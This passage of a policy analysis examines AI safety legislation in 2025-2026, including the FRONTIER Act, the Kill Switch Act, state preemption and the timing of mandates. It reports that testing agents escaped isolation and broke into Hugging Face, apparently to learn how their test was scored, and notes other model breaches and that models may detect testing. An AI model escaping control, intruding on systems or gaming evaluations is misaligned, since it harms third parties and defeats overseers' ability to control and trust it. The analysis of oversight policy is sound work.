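Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the assessors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and let developers of certified models use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. The nonprofit Fathom developed and promoted the idea of approved private verifiers, which reappeared in Congress in 2026.

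On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Nobody can be fined for breaking it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of regulation but mostly concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord resembles the carmakers' pledge on automatic braking, except that the pledge had dates and test speeds by which outsiders could judge it.

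### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but between 11 and 13 July they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

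Other disclosures followed. On 30 July Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September OpenAI said its agents had also probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported. Companies chose what to reveal, so there may have been other breaches.

California's reporting law was already in force, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model's deception of its developer must be reported only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether this clause covers the July test.

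### Federal bills written before and after

The main federal proposal predates the break-in. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page draft on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its sections on safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents, outside audits and whistleblowers. On 25 June a Republican member introduced a separate incident-reporting bill, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

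Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into smaller bills, because a single bill would have had to pass through up to eight committees. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which does not include whistleblower protection.

| Developer | Threshold | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
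| Large | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework, annual outside audit, registration |
| Very large | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in the top group. Their verifiers would do more than Illinois's auditors, because they would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would have to apply this cost-benefit test without reliable figures for the benefits or the risk. The bill also lets the new official in charge raise the computing threshold but not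 lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The government would still bear the burden of proof, since the Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing.

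The sponsors had probably drafted most of this power before they knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. It is not in the contents list of the June draft, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it in detail, and the summary's file name carries the date 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure did give the sponsors an argument. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that the break-in was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

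Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of the most expensive commercial systems to keep the ability to shut them down, an idea already in SB 1047. Developers would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

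But the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the attack on Hugging Face began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Lawmakers would hardly have excluded the event that prompted their bill, so they probably drafted the text before it happened. The FRONTIER Act fits the event better because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident and covers models that a company uses only internally.

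Bills that clearly came after the disclosure are more varied. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The bill would have the government's standards institute develop ways to track and control agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) and a pause in advanced AI development. Other bills would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking.

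In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023. WLRN cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes another Senate bill, on AI risk management and security, from three Democrats led by Mark Warner.

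House Speaker Mike Johnson said in mid-September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 107 House Democrats asked him that same week to cancel a recess and hold a vote. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

### What the companies want

The largest developers now ask for national rules. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The framework behind the bill would cover only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have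 to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents and submit to regular outside review.

Anthropic's proposal would give the government less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. To suspend a model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from officials with political grudges, but a court case could take too long if a model were already spreading.

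Like the appliance manufacturers of the 1980s, the companies would benefit from a single federal law replacing several state laws, and that law would also bind their competitors. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing. That agreement makes a law on these two practices easier to pass. But the developers already follow both practices to some extent, so their support doesn't show that they would accept a rule that forced them to change much.

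### Why the President objects

Trump sees AI as essential to competing with other countries and as driving the American stock market. On 14 September he dismissed the executives' calls for a slowdown, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and he prefers "self-policing".

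His scepticism about the executives' motives is reasonable, since established companies can use regulation to keep out competitors. But the audits and incident reports in the bills now before Congress are unlikely to bankrupt the companies, because the costs look small beside their revenue and the heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. His argument applies better to Sanders's proposed pause.

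The administration has opposed state laws too, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against them. Two months later the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's "unfixable" bill on safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Illinois enacted its law despite the administration's strong opposition, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. Federal pressure therefore seems to work better on states that the President's party controls.

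### The dispute over state law

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The June draft had proposed a three-year limit on state laws about how companies build models.

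Obernolte argues that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The three state laws differ modestly. For example, California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A company could comply with all three by meeting the strictest, so the case for a national standard depends more on what other states might do. Utah's bill, which has extra duties for chatbots that children use, shows how requirements could multiply.

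In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits of all frontier developers, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The bill would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange an audit, so if state duties lapsed at once, developers might not have to do either in the meantime.

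As a compromise, Lieu accepts that federal law may displace state law, but only by setting a minimum that states can exceed. That would meet most of the campaigners' objections, but the companies would lose much of what they want from a national law.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The poll is weak evidence of a mandate for safety rules because the question combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for their demand for power and water.

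The result strengthened the supporters of a federal minimum. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the Act itself. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill could then lose Republican votes, which it would need if the President vetoed it.

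Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House and wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify. More than two dozen members have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to help investigate incidents as they happen.

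On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on what to include in a final law. They had not decided whether to override state rules, nor whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees.

### Did the incident move lawmakers?

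The current AI laws were all enacted before the Hugging Face attack, so it could not have prompted them. The EU's rules and the California and New York laws predate 2026. Illinois's legislature passed its bill on 29 May, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and the governor signed it on 6 July, five days before the attack began.

In Europe, the launch of ChatGPT put some of the pressure on lawmakers that an accident usually does. It was sudden and widely noticed, though it did no comparable harm, and lawmakers already had a bill in progress. The first US state laws depended more on copying and compromise. California's lawmakers dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and New York moved towards California's text. Both states mostly required what leading developers were already doing, which weakened the opposition. Illinois could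 then add audits to a familiar design.

| Proposal in Congress, 2026 | Timing | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, 4 June | Before the break-in | Incident reports, outside audits, licensed verifiers |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, 25 June | Before | A separate bill on incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, mostly from earlier text | Three levels of duties, emergency orders |
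| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Two days after, probably prepared earlier | Shutdown capability |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, September | After | Standards for controlling agents |
| Trahan's revised outline, 19 November | After | Wider incident reports, stronger state laws preserved |

This sequence fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because the leading bill consists mainly of remedies prepared beforehand. It gives much weaker support to the trigger theory, which holds that accidents produce laws, because more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had produced many bills but no statute. A defender of that theory could answer that the break-in killed nobody and that four months is a short time for Congress.

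The incident's effect is also hard to separate from that of other events that autumn. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, the companies' own leaders asked for a slowdown, and an election approached. Public opinion already favoured regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a September poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, but that poll asked a different question, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether the break-in changed public opinion.

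### The delay so far

A reasonable choice for the first official recommendation, which is used to measure the four intervals, is the code of conduct that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023. In it, they asked developers to use independent outside testing and to work towards reporting incidents. For incident reporting, the first interval starts in 2020, when a public database of AI incidents opened. For outside testing, it starts when the group that became METR tested GPT-4, before the model's release in March 2023.

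| Interval | Incident reporting | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *t*₁, demonstration to recommendation | 2020 to 2023, about 3 years | Early 2023 to October 2023, about 7 months |
| *t*₂, recommendation to first American bill | October 2023 to February 2024, 3 months | October 2023 to August 2024 at the latest, 10 months |
| *t*₃, bill to first state law | February 2024 to September 2025, 20 months | August 2024 to July 2026, 22 months |
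| *t*₄, law to the date the duty applies | September 2025 to January 2026, 3 months | July 2026 to January 2028, 18 months |
| Delay, *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ | About 2 years | About 4 years, if Illinois keeps its date |

SB 1047 is the first bill in both columns, although other bills became law. If Newsom had signed it, annual audits would have begun in January 2026, so the veto delayed them by two years. The last interval may also be too short, because it ends when the duty begins, and nobody has yet shown that every developer complies.

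Both delays are far shorter than the 34 years or more for positive train control, mainly because the second interval, the longest for trains, almost disappeared. A federal agency usually has to prove that a practice is worth its cost before requiring it, but state legislators didn't have to and could draft a bill within months. They also asked for much less than the railroads had to build. The third interval has not yet ended for federal law. Congress has had a bill covering both practices since July 2026 at the latest, but unless it passes one before this Congress ends on 3 January, members will have to reintroduce the bills.

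## What the histories imply for requiring safety practices in frontier AI

Delays for frontier AI have so far been much shorter than in older industries. The table lists them in years, counted from the first official recommendation except where noted.

| Practice | *t*₂, to a proposal or bill | *t*₃, to a final rule or law | *t*₄, to compliance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic couplers, from 1889 | Under 4, including *t*₃ | Included in *t*₂ | 7 | Under 11 |
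| Airbags, from the first notice in 1969 | Almost none | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Silica limit under OSHA, from 1974 | 39 | 2.5 | 2 | About 44 |
| Positive train control, from 1987 | 20 | 3 | 11 | About 34 |
| Fuel-tank inerting, from 1996 | 9 | 3 | 9 | About 21 |
| Rear-view cameras, from the 2008 Act | Not counted | 6 | 4 | At least 10 |
| ADS-B In, from 2008 | 17 | Unfinished | Not begun | About 23, if operators comply by 2031 |
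| AI incident reporting, from 2023 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | About 2 |
| Third-party assessment of AI, from 2023 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | About 4, if Illinois keeps its date |

The AI figures measure the time until a duty begins in one state, while most of the others measure the time until full compliance across the country. The older cases are also well known partly because they were slow.

Even two years is a long time in AI. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in two years. It would grow about 13-fold in the 15 months that the Federal Railroad Administration took to write the train control rule, which was fast for a regulator. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, METR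 considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a model that can do longer tasks is not more dangerous in the same proportion. Trains in 2008 still collided in the same ways as trains in 1969, so the remedy stayed useful throughout the delay, but a remedy for today's AI models may stop being useful before it becomes mandatory.

### Testing the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that the two technologies differ too much, but Hatz argues that comparisons can still help because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That is a fair defence of studying the history, but it also means that a useful comparison is not evidence that the same policy would work for AI.

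Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues more directly from similarity. He says that nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens could each kill thousands of people within months, and that AI may soon be able to do the same. He concludes that the incident rules in those fields are promising templates for AI. But industries with similar worst cases can still need different rules. Aviation investigators can recognise a crash and usually recover the wreckage, whereas an AI developer may not notice that its model has done anything wrong.

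The speed of AI development is a reason to act early. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues note that nearly a decade passed between Volvo's first three-point seat belt in 1959 and a federal requirement, and argue that society has only a fraction of that time for AI. They also argue that early choices are hard to undo. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and within a day it had infected 5 to 10 percent of them. Many of the weaknesses it exposed remained when the network became commercial. This history is good evidence that security is hard to add later, but weaker evidence that a regulator in the 1970s would have known what to require.

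Fast change also makes rules obsolete. California's law and the FRONTIER Act identify frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them, but developers have learned to get more from a model by using extra computing power while it runs. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold. The Locomotive Act, by contrast, covered too much, because it applied to light cars that its drafters had not imagined.

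Some AI harms might also be irreversible. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, and people cannot opt out of the effects of a widely used technology. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, but if they are possible at all, the usual method of correcting the rules after accidents could fail badly.

The lack of accident statistics is harder to interpret. The NTSB could count 154 preventable train accidents, while an AI regulator has no such record. Bommasani and colleagues answer that forecasts can also be evidence. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. But they were modelling a physical process that was fairly well understood, and nobody has a comparable model for predicting deaths from an AI system's behaviour in tests. Without statistics, neither opponents nor supporters can show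 whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs, which in practice favours the side that does not bear the burden of proof.

The best argument for caution about requiring AI safety practices is that they are less proven than train control was when the 2008 law required it. Amtrak had already used train control in daily service for years, whereas the evidence that capability tests reduce harm is still indirect.

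Competition between countries is a second reason for caution, and one that President Trump takes seriously. Bommasani and colleagues point out that seat belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive, but they concede that computing crosses borders, unlike cars on a country's roads. An American law can bind a foreign company that sells its models in the United States, but not one that only uses them at home. Hatz describes work by Stafford and colleagues, who modelled technology races and found that safety spending can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Competition is therefore a reasonable objection to requiring a long review before release, but a poor objection to requiring incident reports, which take little of a developer's time.

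A shorter delay should be possible for frontier AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, whereas OSHA had to show that employers across many industries could comply with its silica limit. Some AI companies also want rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed such requests but argued that only a law would bind every company. As with carmakers and automatic braking, the companies may stop supporting rules if they find a standard hard to meet.

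### Whether to wait: incident reporting and approval before release

These premises point in different directions, so the answer depends on the practice. In the waiting condition, *C* is the cost of the mandate, *p* the probability that the practice works, and *H* the harm that a working practice would have prevented during the wait. If there is only a probability *λ* that waiting will settle whether the practice works, and a regulator who learns nothing imposes the mandate anyway, waiting is better when

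*λ*(1 − *p*)*C* > *pH*.

Acting now is better when *H* exceeds *λ*(1 − *p*)*C*/*p*. The inputs below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on them. The last two rows convert harm into deaths using the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death.

| | Incident reporting | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost, *C* | $20 million | $10 billion |
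| Assumed chance of learning by waiting, *λ* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Harm that justifies acting now if *p* = 0.1 | $36 million, about 2.5 deaths | $72 billion, about 5,100 deaths |
| Harm that justifies acting now if *p* = 0.5 | $4 million, about 0.3 deaths | $8 billion, about 560 deaths |

Nobody has good figures for *p* or *H* for either practice. Baker Botts observed in November 2026 that AI had not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, judging by the incidents that leading developers had disclosed. *H* may therefore have been small so far, but that is a poor guide to more capable models. If a working practice would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, that alone adds 100 expected deaths to *H*. In the table, this is more than enough to justify incident reporting but not enough to justify approval.

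Requiring incident reports would probably add little burden, since developers must already report some incidents in California. A regulator would also learn little by waiting, because the reports are the main source of the missing evidence. The case for requiring them now is therefore strong even if *p* is small.

Requiring approval could be a far greater burden, mainly because people would have to wait for useful models. At the current pace, the length of task that models can complete would almost triple during a 180-day review, the period that American drug law allowed after 1962. A regulator could learn more by waiting in this case, but only if it used the time for trials. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, officials could record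 how long their reviews take, what problems they find and what they miss, and Congress could use these records to estimate *C* and *p*.

The formula is still a poor guide to irreversible catastrophes. Waiting may also make evidence harder to get. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

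### Must the evidence come first?

The best-known dispute about the timing of AI rules began with the 2024 debate over SB 1047. The newsletter Transformer reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" during that debate. Many of the people making these calls opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) gave the idea its most careful form. It argued that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies, because otherwise a law might do more harm than good. It called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. In the meantime, it supported more transparency, early warning systems and reports of harm after release, and suggested agreeing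 in advance which policy should follow from which finding. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days after the paper came out, saying that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, but the company never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and technology companies pay for much of their work. Casper and colleagues noted that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors had business affiliations that it did not list.

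They also compared the argument with the tobacco industry's. Bommasani and colleagues tell the same history in the California report. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. From 1954 the companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. The first federal requirement, in 1966, was a one-line warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous". This history shows that an industry can misuse a demand for more evidence, but not that AI companies are doing so. Tobacco companies hid evidence they had, whereas much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk does not yet exist. Undisclosed interests are a reason to read an argument more carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

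The reply usefully distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them keep records or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and five in part, while the United States had only one, a government institute to study AI.

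Critics of this approach fear that process rules would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the list requires. If the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, they say, that is how evidence-based policy should work. They are less convincing on whether developers would keep candid records. They want courts to be able to compare developers' safety records, which would reward good practice but could also lead lawyers to keep those records as sparse as possible. Whistleblower protection and outside inspection would reduce this problem.

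Several people who wrote the 2024 statement also helped write the California report, which narrowed the disagreement. In it, Bommasani and colleagues treat historical comparisons and simulations as evidence and recommend policies that generate more evidence. But their comparisons make early action look easier than it is. In their three main cases (the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels), earlier action would probably have helped. Their three shorter cases (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) are successes. None resembles the ignition interlock or the first antilock truck brakes, where regulators acted too soon. They do acknowledge that AI companies may have different motives from tobacco and oil companies.

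Older cases support first requiring practices that produce evidence, but only where missing evidence is the main obstacle. In 2010, the FAA decided against requiring ADS-B In partly because it lacked evidence, which a trial in a few hundred aircraft might have supplied. But more trials of train control would not have settled the dispute over its cost. Lawmakers who require AI incident reports will still have to decide how much risk to accept.

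### The case against waiting for a warning shot

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe expect a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", to persuade lawmakers first. Other campaigners think it is a mistake to rely on this, because people may not recognise the event as a warning. If an AI system caused deaths in intensive care units, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the cause, the public might have lost interest. On this view, an accident changes minds only if people already understand what it would mean.

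The history of steamboat explosions supports this argument, because disputes about their cause lasted for years and contributed to a weak law. But recognising a warning is not enough to produce a law. Members of Congress quickly saw the significance of the attack on Hugging Face, yet Congress had passed no law by December.

A small accident may not come first. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Suppose that small AI accidents are *a* times as frequent as catastrophes, and that each leads to an effective law with probability *s*. If these rates stay constant and the accidents are independent, the chance of getting the law before the first catastrophe is

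*as*/(*as* + 1).

If small accidents are nine times as common as catastrophes, the chance of getting an effective law before the first catastrophe is 90 percent if every small accident produces such a law, but only 50 percent if one in nine does. The real rates are unknown, and this simple model ignores the time needed to pass a law.

Defenders of the idea reply that policy windows are real and that it would be foolish not to prepare for them. They suggest keeping proposals ready, getting to know lawmakers and avoiding exaggerated claims that would damage campaigners' credibility. The drug law of 1938 and the train control law show that such preparation can succeed. But a shock can also push policy away from safety requirements. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States spent far more on science and raced to catch up. If a foreign rival's AI caused the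 next shock, Congress might well speed up American AI development.

### Choosing a design

Statutory deadlines have mostly worked. OSHA finished rules with a timetable in a little over half the time it took to finish others. But NHTSA missed its deadline for rear-view cameras by three years, and Congress's 2012 order on ADS-B In failed because it depended on a check that the equipment was ready. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days. That is probably unrealistic, since the quickest of OSHA's 58 significant rules took 15 months. Congress could waive some of the usual steps, as it did for the rule on needle injuries, or write simple duties into the law itself. California's reporting duty began three months after the governor signed the law because no agency had to write a rule first.

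The same problem affects the SAFE AI Act, a draft that two House Democrats and a Republican released in December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the trend in task length continued, models would by then complete tasks about 23 times as long. A new regulator may need that much time to hire staff and write standards, but it could start collecting incident reports sooner.

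The details will go out of date quickly, so someone must be able to change them without a new statute. The recombinant DNA guidelines and the Montreal Protocol both had a procedure for this, but the Locomotive Act did not. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators be able to replace the way they measure which models a rule covers, not just adjust the number. The FRONTIER Act falls short of that because it only allows its threshold to be raised. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Such a broad power needs public reasons and review by the courts, because a later administration could also weaken rules through the power to update them, as happened with offshore drilling.

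An independent investigator would help turn incidents into recommendations. Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would first write a case explaining why its model does not threaten national security, then report within 24 hours any event that weakened that case. This usefully covers near misses without listing them in advance. But it applies only to models that developers have released to the public, so it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega's government agency could also investigate incidents and order every relevant developer to fix its safeguards. That would be faster than the American system for aviation, where the NTSB can only make recommendations. But an agency that both regulates and investigates may have to investigate its own mistakes, which is why Congress separated the two jobs in aviation. A reasonable compromise would be a separate investigator whose recommendations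 the regulator must answer by a fixed date, though the regulator could still refuse them, as has happened with the NTSB's recommendations.

If a duty begins when a test gives a particular result, people can agree on the response while they still disagree about the danger. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint of this kind in 2024. Such a trigger could have strengthened the carmakers' pledge on automatic braking. Its weakness in AI is that the developer usually runs the test and the model may detect that it is being tested. One remedy is to make the duty apply unless the developer can rule out the danger. Anthropic voluntarily took this approach in May 2025, adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed.

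A law could go further and put the whole burden of proof on developers. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This burden helped Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide off the market, but she could ask for evidence that scientists knew how to produce. An AI regulator would have to judge safety arguments that rest on immature tests, so it might approve dangerous models or delay harmless ones. It would also need enough staff to avoid the slow reviews that held up train control. For now, requiring developers to explain their safety case to an outsider seems more sensible than treating approval as proof of safety.

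Expiry dates can remove a bad rule, but they can also end a good one before its replacement is ready, as OSHA's six-month limit on emergency standards risks doing. The opposite risk is a term so long that it forces no real review. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which AI companies would renew their right to operate every ten years. A scheduled review every year or two, with the rule staying in force until the regulator changes it, would suit AI better than a short or long expiry term. Expiry makes more sense for an emergency order to stop a model, because the government should have to justify the order again to keep it in force.

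Of these measures, preparing bills before an accident has the best record and costs the least. A bill prepared this way can still have gaps. The Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Drafters can reduce this risk by checking whether their text would cover past and imagined incidents.

They also need to decide whether federal law should override state laws before there is pressure to pass something quickly. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the three leading bills would all leave stronger state laws in place. The tobacco industry's history supports that change. Bommasani and colleagues note that weak federal regulation of cigarettes displaced stronger state efforts, and that one state had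 considered putting a skull and crossbones on every packet.
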